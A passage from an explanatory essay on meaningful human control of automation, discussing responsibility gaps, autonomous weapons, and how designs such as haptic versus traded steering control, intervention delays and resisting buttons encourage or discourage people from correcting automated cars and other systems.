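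The appeal could also affect cases about discouraging designs. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) describes a brief asking the court to reject a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". In all four systems that Mueller and colleagues compared, the automation stays off after the driver brakes. If the court accepted the argument, a manufacturer might answer a complaint about its half-minute delay before automation resumes by saying that resuming sooner is also non-standard. A manufacturer would find it harder to defend a loud chime this way, because it can remove the chime without adding anything.

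### Which responsibility gaps a discouraging design opens

Juries and prosecutors look backwards, for someone who should pay or go to prison. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that this is only part of responsibility, and that AI can open four different gaps:

- A culpability gap exists when people contribute to an avoidable harm but all have a legitimate excuse, so that nobody is open to fair blame.
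- A moral accountability gap exists when people become less able to understand and explain to one another why they acted as they did.
- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation of decisions made by public bodies.
- An active responsibility gap exists when the people who design or use a system are not aware enough of their duty to prevent harm, or not able or motivated enough to fulfil it.

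A discouraging design creates a culpability gap only if the driver and everyone at the manufacturer have a full excuse. Few drivers who see a van and wait would have one, and ignorance is a poor excuse for manufacturers given the research on how monitoring affects people. More likely, two or more parties share the blame and the driver takes most of it.

However, the driver may have trouble explaining the crash. Someone who has learned to avoid a chime without thinking about it may not know why they hesitated. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci usually attribute a moral accountability gap to opaque software or complicated organisations, but a habit can be just as opaque to the person who has it. Engineers could also have trouble explaining the crash if one team chose the chime, another chose the delay, and nobody discussed their combined effect.

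A design that discourages intervention can weaken public accountability when a public body uses it. If a clerk at a Polish job centre accepted the software's category for an unemployed person out of fear of a supervisor, and that person asked for the reasons, they would learn only what the software had produced. The file would not mention the clerk's fear, which better explained the decision.

A discouraging design is most certain to damage active responsibility, because this damage does not depend on a crash. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, following the philosophers van de Poel and Sand, distinguish not recognising an obligation from lacking the capacity or inclination to meet it. An engineer who thinks the chime is just a sound effect does not recognise the obligation. The driver knows that they ought to brake but has become less inclined to. This gap opens during the first months of driving,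 and a manufacturer can find it by studying drivers before anyone is hurt.

### The case that there are no responsibility gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, reject the idea that blame can be appropriate when there is nobody to receive it. Their later paper gives a precise definition to argue against. On this definition, a responsibility gap exists exactly when:

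1. an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, and
2. no human being is blameworthy for it.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the two conditions never both hold. A person is blameworthy only if they are a moral agent, had causal control over what happened, and knew or should have known that it was wrong. If everyone involved has a good excuse or justification, the harm was in all likelihood an accident, so blame is not fitting and condition 1 fails. In other cases, somebody lacked control at the time but could have prevented the harm earlier, as a drunk driver could have. That person is indirectly to blame, so condition 2 fails. For harms caused by machines, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest that the indirect blame may belong to designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators.

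The argument works well for the van. If the manufacturer should have known what the chime would do, its staff are indirectly to blame. If nobody could have known, and the driver's mistake was innocent, the crash was a terrible accident, like the collapse of a bridge that engineers had built with proper care.

Responsibility is harder to assign when many people each make a small mistake. The chime may have been slightly too loud, the delay slightly too long and the advertising slightly exaggerated, with no single mistake deserving much blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks discuss treating the company itself as a moral agent and blaming it, a solution popular among philosophers who study organisations. This works only if a company can respond to moral reasons as a person does, and philosophers disagree about whether it can.

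The argument shows at most that blame is never truly fitting when nobody deserves it. Blame could still *seem* fitting to the people affected, and in that weaker sense there are responsibility gaps. These gaps can also do harm, since people who find nobody to blame may look for a scapegoat, as the philosopher John Danaher warns in work cited by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. In a crash with partial automation, the driver is the obvious scapegoat.

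Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the search for blame distracts from the real problem, which they call a control gap. A machine has a control gap when its causal control falls short of the guidance control it should imitate, which exposes people to more risk than is morally acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add that people have a "duty of moral control" to close such gaps. They list four ways to do so: making artificial agents into moral agents, providing meaningful human control, safety engineering, and social control.

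This description fits the car with the chime well, because the car had a control gap long before it crashed. The gap would exist even if every driver who failed to brake were fully to blame, because blaming drivers afterwards does not make the road safer.

Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and replaces it with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame, and a control misalignment is a fault in how control is distributed. The first concept fits the Florida case. Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain data from the crash did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for deliberate violations. Somebody was to blame for the crash with or without the data,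 but it would have been harder to show who without it.

A discouraging design can create an epistemic gap even when nobody hides anything. A crash record may show that the driver braked late but not that the same driver braked promptly in the first month and did so less and less often afterward. An investigator who saw only the last ten seconds would probably blame the driver's character.

### What each view tells a designer to do

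The invented figures for the car with the chime show where the views differ. With the chime, nobody braked in 3.8% of the situations that called for it. The figure was 1.4% without the chime, and 1.5% with the chime and better automation. The table shows the effects of four possible changes, assuming that anything up to 2% is morally acceptable.

| Change | Active responsibility gap | Control gap | Epistemic responsibility gap |
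|---|---|---|---|
| **Remove the chime and the delay** | Narrows, because drivers become more willing to brake | Closes (1.4%) | Stays |
| **Keep the chime and improve the automation** | Stays | Closes (1.5%) | Stays |
| **Record how each driver's braking changes over time** | Stays, unless someone acts on the records | Stays, unless someone acts on the records | Narrows |
| **Pay every victim from a fund, whoever was at fault** | Stays | Stays | Stays |

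The second row shows the main disagreement. A designer who cares only about control gaps can keep the chime as long as the software improves enough, but one who cares about active responsibility has to remove it or stop relying on drivers to brake. The control-gap view has the advantage of focusing directly on what pedestrians care about. But the 1.5% holds only if drivers remain as observant as before, which is hard to assume when the design discourages them from braking.

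Under the control-gap view, somebody must also decide how much risk is acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise this problem for a similar proposal by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who accept that nobody may be to blame for some accidents, as long as the risk is fairly distributed and as low as technology allows. If engineers set the limit alone, they may sincerely believe they did all anyone could expect, while an informed public would have expected more. The same could happen with the 2% in the example.

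A compensation fund is worth having because it would help the victims. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on it to settle who is responsible, a mistake they call "legal solutionism". A rich manufacturer can afford to pay compensation without changing the chime.

A designer can follow Veluwenkamp's revision, by keeping better records and giving control to the right people, and also remove the chime. The order of these changes matters when money is short. Removing the chime probably costs much less than eliminating three-fifths of the automation's errors, and it is the only change in the table that narrows two of the gaps.

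### Whether military systems need meaningful human control

The driver who hit the van could have intervened at the time, but some weapons give a soldier no chance to intervene after launch. Nathan Wood (2026) argues that a machine with nobody in the loop can extend its user's will. He thinks the armed forces still need meaningful human control, but that they can establish it before launch.

Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. People have to be in the policy loop. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from farms and building sites, or use it only at night when farmers are at home. The commander can also limit its range, make it switch itself off after an hour, and require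 matching readings from several kinds of sensor before it fires. Each limit removes some of the things that could go wrong. Wood calls a requirement for direct control over each attack a ban in disguise, because it would also forbid anti-missile defences that many armed forces already use.

Wood also rejects the tracking condition as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply it to weapons. His example is a thermostat that adjusts an office to suit its owner. A colleague whose medical condition requires a warm room is coming to a meeting, but the thermostat has no information about this and lets the room get cold. Wood says the owner controlled the thermostat throughout and simply forgot about the colleague.

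A defender of tracking can reply that the system includes the owner, who could have responded to the colleague's needs. So the example shows how easily people can have control and use it badly, but not that control is possible when no part of the system can respond to moral reasons. A similar disagreement arose over the commander who knowingly makes an unlawful attack.

Others disagree with Wood from both sides. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) argues that states should prohibit weapons with no human in the loop, but that some weapons a person supervises and can override may be acceptable under strict conditions. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command" in military discussions. It calls building autonomous systems and then restricting them to satisfy a demand for control paradoxical. Wood's example of an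 anti-tank weapon suggests there is no paradox, because the restrictions make it reasonable to let the weapon operate alone.

Even when a weapon can't be recalled, and so no soldier can be discouraged from recalling it, its design can discourage the planning that Wood relies on. If accepting the default settings takes one click and excluding a farm takes an hour, tired planners will exclude fewer farms. Wood's account also assumes that the people who use these weapons are competent and act in good faith, but such people can still be short of time.

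Wood is more worried about software that recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person. He argues that people who defer to its recommendations "offload" their will to it, even if they make every final choice. An officer who could override the software but has learned not to is in the firing loop but controls very little. By this standard, a weapon that such an officer supervises could be under less human control than one that a careful planner has launched and cannot call back.

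## How shared control can be designed so that people use it

An officer can learn not to override targeting software, and a driver can learn not to brake, even when their controls work. Adding controls that are just as unpleasant to use would help neither of them much. Designers can do more by making corrections easier, for example by reducing how hard the person has to push and how long they have to wait afterwards.

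### Four properties and a test for each

In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues propose four properties that would help a system of people and AI satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions. They wanted requirements that a development team could act on.

Engineers already define an operational design domain for an automated car, which is the road types, weather and other conditions in which it can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to define a moral domain as well, which covers what the system ought to do and not just what it can do. People can use a hammer as a weapon, for example, but ought to use it for nails. The system should stay within the moral domain.

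People and AI also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. For example, if a driver believes that the car is in charge while the car's software treats the driver as in charge, neither is controlling the car.

People need enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues borrow a rule about this from the engineer Frank Flemisch and his co-authors:

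responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority to control, or have authority over more than they are able to control.

Finally, explicit links should connect what the AI does to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. A forward link exists when someone who makes a decision about the system knows they are responsible for its effects. A backward link exists when investigators can readily identify the human decisions behind an outcome. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be stricter than the original tracing condition.

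They did not write these properties with discouraging designs in mind, but each one suggests a test.

| Property | Test for a discouraging design | The car that hit the van |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral domain** | Does the system operate anywhere that it both needs people's corrections and discourages them? | Yes. Its maker relies on drivers to brake, and the chime penalises them for it. |
| **Compatible representations** | Do the person and the system's design agree about who will act next? | No. The driver expected the car to brake, and the design depended on the driver. |
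| **Ability and authority** | After months of use, do people still act in time on what they are responsible for? | No. The driver had learned to wait. |
| **Links to responsible people** | Can an investigator trace people's reluctance to a design decision whose maker expected to answer for it? | Unclear. It depends on what the manufacturer recorded and what its staff understood. |

The rule about responsibility, authority and ability is not enough by itself to identify the problem. The driver who hit the van had the ability and authority to brake but had become less inclined to do so, and the rule does not cover inclination. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues come close to this point when they warn that final authority is not enough, since a driver may get out of practice and a manager may sign off on software's hiring recommendations without really assessing the candidates. They count both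 as a lack of ability. That fits the out-of-practice driver, but the manager may be able to read the applications and simply not do it. A test of this property should therefore measure what people do after long use as well as what they are able to do.

### Correcting a design that people have adapted to

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, draws nine principles from work on defence, driving and healthcare, and from related ideas about oversight. Some restate the tracking and tracing conditions, and others require redundancy, clear roles for people and machines, and the involvement of many stakeholders. Its framework sorts everyone and everything that influences a system into three levels. The closest level contains the machine, its user and perhaps a remote supervisor. The middle level contains designers, trainers and the operating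 environment, and the outer level contains governments, regulators and the public.

The framework is most useful here for its account of how control changes once a system is in use. In proximal updating, the user or the software learns from experience. In distal updating, somebody further away makes a deliberate change, as when a manufacturer sends out new software or a regulator requires more training. Calvert expects proximal updating to make users better at exerting control, but the driver who hit the van learned from experience not to brake. Proximal updating can therefore reduce control, and somebody at a distance has to notice this and reverse it. A manufacturer could monitor how readily its customers brake over their first months, and send out an update that removes the chime if they become slower to brake.

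Redundancy means having a backup for when something fails, and Calvert notes that the user can be that backup. In the earlier invented example, drivers caught 72% of the automation's errors without the chime and 24% with it. An engineer who counts the driver as a backup should use the catch rate for people who are used to the design rather than the rate for alert newcomers.

Calvert also wants designers to define the points at which a person should step in, such as when a doctor approves an AI diagnosis. But whether people use these points depends on how they and the system share control, which varies too much between applications for a general framework to settle. Steering is a useful example because engineers can measure how much effort a correction takes.

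### Two ways to share a steering wheel

In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel at the same time. ("Haptic" means relating to touch.) It works as a loop that repeats many times a second:

1. The automation chooses a path and works out the steering angle that would follow it, called the reference angle.
2. A motor pushes the wheel towards that angle.
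3. The driver feels the push and adds their own force, with it or against it.
4. The wheel moves according to the combined force, and the car follows.

The motor keeps pushing whatever the driver does, so a driver who disagrees has to keep correcting it.

In traded control, full authority passes back and forth:

1. The automation steers by itself while a sensor measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel.
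2. If the driver's force crosses a threshold, the motor stops pushing.
3. The driver steers alone.
4. Once the driver's force has stayed below the threshold for a set time, the motor gradually takes over again.

A simple law for the motor in haptic shared control is:

automation torque = stiffness × (reference angle − actual angle)

Torque is turning force, measured in newton metres (N m), and stiffness is how much torque the motor adds for each degree between the wheel's angle and the automation's reference angle. Suppose the stiffness is 0.1 N m per degree and the reference angle is 0 degrees, or straight ahead, but the driver holds the wheel at 15 degrees to go round a cyclist. The motor applies 0.1 × (0 − 15) = −1.5 N m, with the minus sign showing that it pushes back towards the reference angle. If we ignore friction and the forces from the tyres, the driver has to apply 1.5 N m the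 other way for as long as they hold the wheel there. That is roughly like supporting an 800-gram weight hanging from the side of an ordinary steering wheel. With twice the stiffness, the driver would have to apply 3 N m.

Stiffness therefore determines how hard the driver must work to steer against the automation. At zero stiffness, the driver steers an ordinary car. Suryana describes guidance strength as a spectrum from subtle hints, with the driver dominant, to torques strong enough to drive the car.

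The next table compares the effort of intervening under the two arrangements. It assumes that a car with traded control has a stiffness of 0.1 N m per degree and a threshold of 0.2 N m.

| Distance from the reference angle | Haptic, 0.1 N m per degree | Haptic, 0.2 N m per degree | Traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 degree** | 0.1 N m | 0.2 N m | 0.1 N m |
| **5 degrees** | 0.5 N m | 1.0 N m | Nothing, after a peak of 0.2 N m |
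| **15 degrees** | 1.5 N m | 3.0 N m | Nothing, after a peak of 0.2 N m |

Under haptic shared control, the torque needed to override the automation rises with the size of the disagreement, so drivers must steer hardest against it when it is most wrong. A designer could lower the stiffness whenever the automation's confidence estimate is low, but this would not help in a silent failure, when the estimate is high and the automation is wrong. A fixed limit on the torque would be more dependable. With a limit of 0.5 N m, a correction of 15 degrees would require no more torque than one of 5 degrees.

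Making the motor as weak as possible wouldn't solve the problem either, because drivers can also tell from its torque what the automation is doing. If the wheel starts to turn towards a motorcycle, they feel it before the car has moved far. In the earlier formula, haptic guidance could raise *d*, the chance that the driver notices an error, while its resistance lowers *e*, the chance that they act on it.

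### What happened when drivers tried both

In May 2026, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* reported a driving simulator experiment that compared the two arrangements. The researchers recruited 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 from the student and research community at Delft. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and repeatedly drove a 1.4-kilometre stretch of rural road, taking about 103 seconds each time. The simulator fixed the car's speed at 50 km/h, so participants could only steer. They repeatedly had to pull into the oncoming lane to overtake vehicles travelling at 40 km/h. They drove once by hand and then eight times with automation, four times under each arrangement in random order.

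Every automated trial contained a silent failure. The automation steered towards a motorcycle as if its sensors had not detected it, and would have hit it without the participant's intervention. The motorcycle's position varied between trials. Under traded control, the automation yielded control of the steering when the participant applied more than 0.2 N m of torque, and began to resume control once the participant's torque had stayed below that threshold for more than a second.

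The researchers predicted eight differences in how people would drive and found four of them. Under haptic shared control, participants reacted to the failure 1.33 standard deviations sooner and took over 1.37 standard deviations more often. Their strongest push on the wheel was 0.57 standard deviations gentler, and the shortest time to collision (how long the car would have taken to hit the motorcycle on its current course) was 0.35 standard deviations longer. The two arrangements did not clearly differ in smoothness, how often participants reversed their steering, how far they departed from the automation's path, or how much they and the automation pushed against each other.

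Of the four differences, the one in time to collision has the weakest support. If a study runs eight independent tests at the usual 5% level and no real differences exist, there is still about a one-in-three chance that at least one result will be significant. Suryana's dissertation, which reports the same experiment, uses a stricter threshold to allow for this. The other three differences meet it, but the difference in time to collision does not.

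Two of those three are also hard to interpret, because the researchers measured them differently under each arrangement. Under haptic shared control, a reaction began when the participant and the automation started to push against each other, and each new bout of pushing counted as a takeover. Under traded control, a reaction began when authority passed to the participant. The automation then stayed disengaged for at least a second, which left less opportunity to register another takeover. Some of the extra takeovers under haptic shared control may therefore be repeated bouts of pushing during a single correction.

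The next table gives Suryana's figures for how much lower participants' ratings out of 10 were under traded control, after adjusting for differences in how people drove.

| Statement | Rating under traded control | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| **I felt safe** | 1.17 lower | Yes |
| **I had sufficient control** | 1.03 lower | Yes |
| **I understood the car's behaviour** | 0.85 lower | Yes |
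| **The car and I were working together** | 0.79 lower | Yes |
| **I trusted the car** | 0.68 lower | Yes |
| **The car understood my intentions** | 0.38 lower | No |
| **I felt responsible** | 0.28 lower | No |

The researchers had made no predictions about these differences, so they treat them as leads for later experiments. They had predicted 15 links between ratings and driving behaviour, and confirmed only one. Participants felt less understood by the car when there was more steering conflict. The researchers measured this conflict by multiplying the driver's torque by the automation's whenever the two pushed in opposite directions. The car followed a path recorded in advance, so it could not have understood any of the participants. A manufacturer could therefore make drivers feel understood by tuning the steering alone.

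Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants who reacted later to the failure tended to feel more in control. Complacency could explain this, if people who felt in control paid less attention. The researchers doubt it, because haptic shared control produced both a stronger feeling of control and faster reactions. But their statistical model had already accounted for which type of control participants used. Haptic shared control could make everyone react faster and feel more in control, even if the people who felt most in control with either type were still the slowest to react. Alternatively, late reactions may require bigger corrections, which feel more like being in control. Under either explanation, a high rating for control is poor evidence that a driver will act in time.

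The participants' comments fit the idea that drivers notice how hard it is to disagree with the car. They felt more in control when they could easily override the car and always had access to the wheel. They felt less in control when the car pushed against them, which they reported under both arrangements. Four said it took effort to readjust after abrupt takeovers.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* suggests that some arrangements erode people's control "because the system's design discourages its exercise". The experiment supports this only indirectly. Participants drove for about 14 minutes after being warned that the automation might cause collisions, and in every trial it put the car on a collision course with a motorcycle. The driver who hit the van had experienced months of nearly faultless automated driving and had no such warning. The researchers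 also tested simple versions of both arrangements, without the sounds that might alert a driver to a handover, and they present their results as preliminary. Testing whether haptic shared control keeps people willing to intervene would require a study lasting months in which the automation hardly ever failed.

### Continuous sharing or a clean handover

Engineers disagree about whether continuous sharing or traded control better avoids the pitfalls of automation, and de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink debated the question in a 2023 paper. Supporters of continuous sharing can argue that it keeps drivers steering, so they do not have to take over in an emergency or work out whether the car has just returned control to them. Traded control may let drivers become complacent between interventions, and a badly timed handover can disorient them. The survey by Mueller and colleagues also supports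 continuous sharing, since owners were more willing to steer if their lane centring stayed on when they did.

With a clean handover, only one party steers at a time, so the driver knows whose job it is and an investigator can find out later. Under continuous sharing, the driver and the system both shape the car's path. One participant in the Delft experiment felt forced into certain moves under haptic shared control, and felt less responsible as a result. The driver also has to keep pushing for as long as the disagreement lasts, whereas a handover ends it at once. Continuous sharing doesn't guarantee caution either. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention drivers who speed when they have steering assistance.

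The Delft results favour continuous sharing for a driver who has to correct the car often and quickly. They are weaker evidence about long, dull drives, where supporters expect the biggest benefit.

The comparison also depends on how much effort and delay each arrangement imposes on a driver who intervenes. In the experiment, the automation began to return after about a second. The car that hit the van also trades control, but its automation takes half a minute to switch back on. A driver who made 20 corrections on a journey would wait about 20 seconds in total for the automation to begin returning under the Delft rule, and ten minutes in the other car. Haptic shared control with a very stiff wheel could discourage drivers as much as that ten-minute wait. A buyer or regulator would learn more from the torque needed to override the automation and the delay before it returns than from the name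 of the arrangement.

### Intervening without shutting the system down

Many machines let people either leave the automation alone or stop it completely. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, proposes an intermediate option, in which a person changes what an automated process does for a limited time and the process then resumes by itself.

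Herrmann's main example is a car that parks itself. If a group of small children approaches, the driver can pause the car until they have passed. If the car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree, the driver can take over and finish parking by hand. With a better interface, the driver could instead tell the car to change direction earlier this one time and let it continue. The options require different amounts of mental effort, but none requires the driver to remember to restore the normal settings afterwards. Herrmann argues that an interface should show people which interventions are possible, make them quick to start and easy to undo, and make it obvious when the automation has resumed.

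In the four systems that Mueller and colleagues compared, the accelerator already works as a temporary intervention, while the brake shuts the automation down. Treating the brake like the accelerator would remove the delay that got the driver who hit the van into the habit of waiting. But it would also be dangerous, because the car would speed up by itself when a driver who had braked for a child lifted their foot. A safer compromise would be to keep lane centring on and have the car hold its lower speed until the driver presses a button on the wheel. Resuming would then take a moment instead of half a minute.

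Temporary interventions can also teach people when to trust a system. Suppose software at a factory recommends replacing a pump because its pressure is fluctuating. An operator who doubts this can ignore the alert for now, keep a spare pump ready, and see whether the old one fails. They can also raise the alert threshold for a while and check whether the new setting would still have caught past failures. An operator who can only accept the alert or switch the software off learns much less.

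Herrmann wants interventions to be exceptions, because people who have to intervene repeatedly would be better off with a different or reconfigured system. Frequent corrections are therefore a reason for distal updating. Herrmann also thinks people should have to monitor a system only at particular times or for particular reasons. This suits factory software better than partial driving automation, where drivers must watch constantly because even an easy way to intervene doesn't help if they haven't noticed the motorcycle.

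### Buttons that push back

Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bring Buttons Back* that touchscreens and hidden automation have made it harder for people to see what a machine is doing and to step in. In their account of a collision involving the warship USS *John S. McCain*, steering and throttle controls buried in touchscreen menus led to unintended actions and delays. They also report that Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, will give its top rating only to cars with physical controls for certain essential functions.

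One proposal is to use buttons and switches that move by themselves. A switch can flip when the automation changes something, so that its position always shows the current state. A button can resist a person's push, or retract completely, when pressing it would be unsafe. It can also rise from the panel as a suggestion to press it. For example, a button that connects a generator to the power grid could become easier to press as the generator synchronized with the grid, though an operator in a hurry might still be able to force it.

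A switch that showed whether the car or the driver was steering would help the two have compatible representations. A button that resists being pressed is riskier. In the generator example, the resistance is useful because it reflects a real danger that the machine can measure. But a machine that has failed to detect a problem may resist the action that would solve it. Goedicke and colleagues also imagine a chemical plant where the cover over the emergency stop button opens when conditions become unstable. During a silent failure the cover would stay closed, and operators who had come to rely on it might assume that all was well. A control that people need for correcting undetected errors should therefore be equally easy to use at all times.

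Goedicke and colleagues have built early prototypes, but they present the idea mainly as a design concept and have not yet established whether it works. A useful first experiment would make the automation fail without detecting the failure and test whether people still press the button.

### Responsibility and the sense of danger

If Suryana is right that operators feel responsible only while they continuously perceive a potential hazard, making controls easy and convenient to use will not be enough. Suryana's dissertation concludes that drivers felt less responsible during routine, low-risk driving. Some simulator participants said they felt more responsible while overtaking and less responsible on a straight or quiet road, and one attributed a stronger sense of responsibility to distrust of an unfamiliar system.

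The ratings fit the proposition less well. Participants felt considerably safer under haptic shared control, so by that reasoning they should have felt less responsible, but their responsibility ratings were no lower. The test is not decisive, because every automated trial contained a near-collision, which gave participants little chance to stop perceiving danger. But the ratings suggest that people can feel safer without feeling less responsible, at least when they still have something to do.

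Even if the proposition is true, it would be a poor guide to design. A manufacturer could keep drivers worried by making the automation worse, but that would endanger people. It could also warn drivers about hazards that do not exist, but they would probably learn to ignore the warnings, as doctors learn to ignore medication alerts. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* similarly notes that giving drivers more to correct may strengthen their sense of responsibility but make the car less safe.

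A manufacturer could instead tell drivers about real hazards, for example by marking junctions where other drivers have recently had to correct the same software. It could also leave drivers part of the steering, which gives them a reason other than fear to watch the road. Both methods can work without making drivers feel more responsible. Other road users need the driver to brake, and the driver's feeling of responsibility helps them only if it leads to braking.

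### Whether more hands-on control is more meaningful

Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), who helped to develop the theory of meaningful human control, doubt that getting drivers to steer and brake more is the right aim. Their paper, *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, discusses city streets where automated cars meet pedestrians, cyclists and ordinary drivers. One proposal is to leave difficult situations to the person in the driving seat. The three researchers note that monitoring automation and taking over from it are known to be difficult, and that manufacturers could use contracts to shift responsibility onto drivers who cannot do what the contracts require. Drivers would then have operational control, meaning direct control of the steering and speed, without the moral control that responsibility depends on. The researchers would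 bring the driver back only when no other arrangement would satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions better.

The steering law supports them on one point, that a driver's effort doesn't measure how well the car responds to the driver's reasons. A driver who holds a very stiff wheel 15 degrees from the automation's target angle is working hard, and is about as hands-on as a driver can be. If the designer doubles the stiffness, the driver works twice as hard for the same result.

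But the objection does not account for the motorcycles in the simulator. The automation did not respond to them, so the system could track the reason to avoid a collision only through the driver's hands-on control. Whenever automation fails silently and nothing else can catch the error, the whole system needs hands-on control to respond to such reasons.

Mecacci and colleagues' objection is strong for cars that almost never need correcting, but weak for cars with partial automation whose makers still rely on the driver. Suppose the automation misses 100 obstacles in a million and drivers notice 80% of its errors, as before. If 30% of those who notice also act, nobody responds to 76 of those 100 obstacles. If 90% act, nobody responds to 28. Making drivers more willing to intervene would therefore prevent 48 failures in a million, but it would do more harm than good if it also led them to cause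 50 equally serious accidents by steering when they should not. If the automation instead misses 50 obstacles in 1,000, as in the earlier example, the same change would prevent 24,000 failures in a million, which would far outweigh a few dozen mistakes by drivers.

Mecacci and colleagues sketch an alternative for a pedestrian crossing. They put the people involved on four levels, from lowest to highest: pedestrians and cyclists, the people in the cars, the designers, and the road authorities and society. The system responds to the lowest level whose reasons are compatible with those of every level above, so cars normally stop for a pedestrian. If a driver refuses to stop, the car takes control from the driver and stops. If a pedestrian stands in the road just to hold up traffic, the people in the cars get priority and can honk or drive carefully around the pedestrian, but the system still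 prevents them from hitting anyone. Everyone keeps control as long as their reasons are compatible with those of the levels above, so giving control to pedestrians need not mean taking it from drivers.

The proposal works only if the system can recognise whose reasons are compatible, and Mecacci and colleagues leave much of this to future research. A failure that the system doesn't detect would be especially dangerous under their rule. Suppose a driver swerves over a solid line to avoid a motorcycle the sensors have missed. Mecacci and colleagues accept that such a manoeuvre can be justified, but the software would detect only a driver breaking a traffic law for no apparent reason. If it then took control from the driver, it would steer back towards the motorcycle. Until automation can reliably detect its own mistakes, a car in this situation should at most resist the driver with a force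 that an ordinary person can easily overcome.
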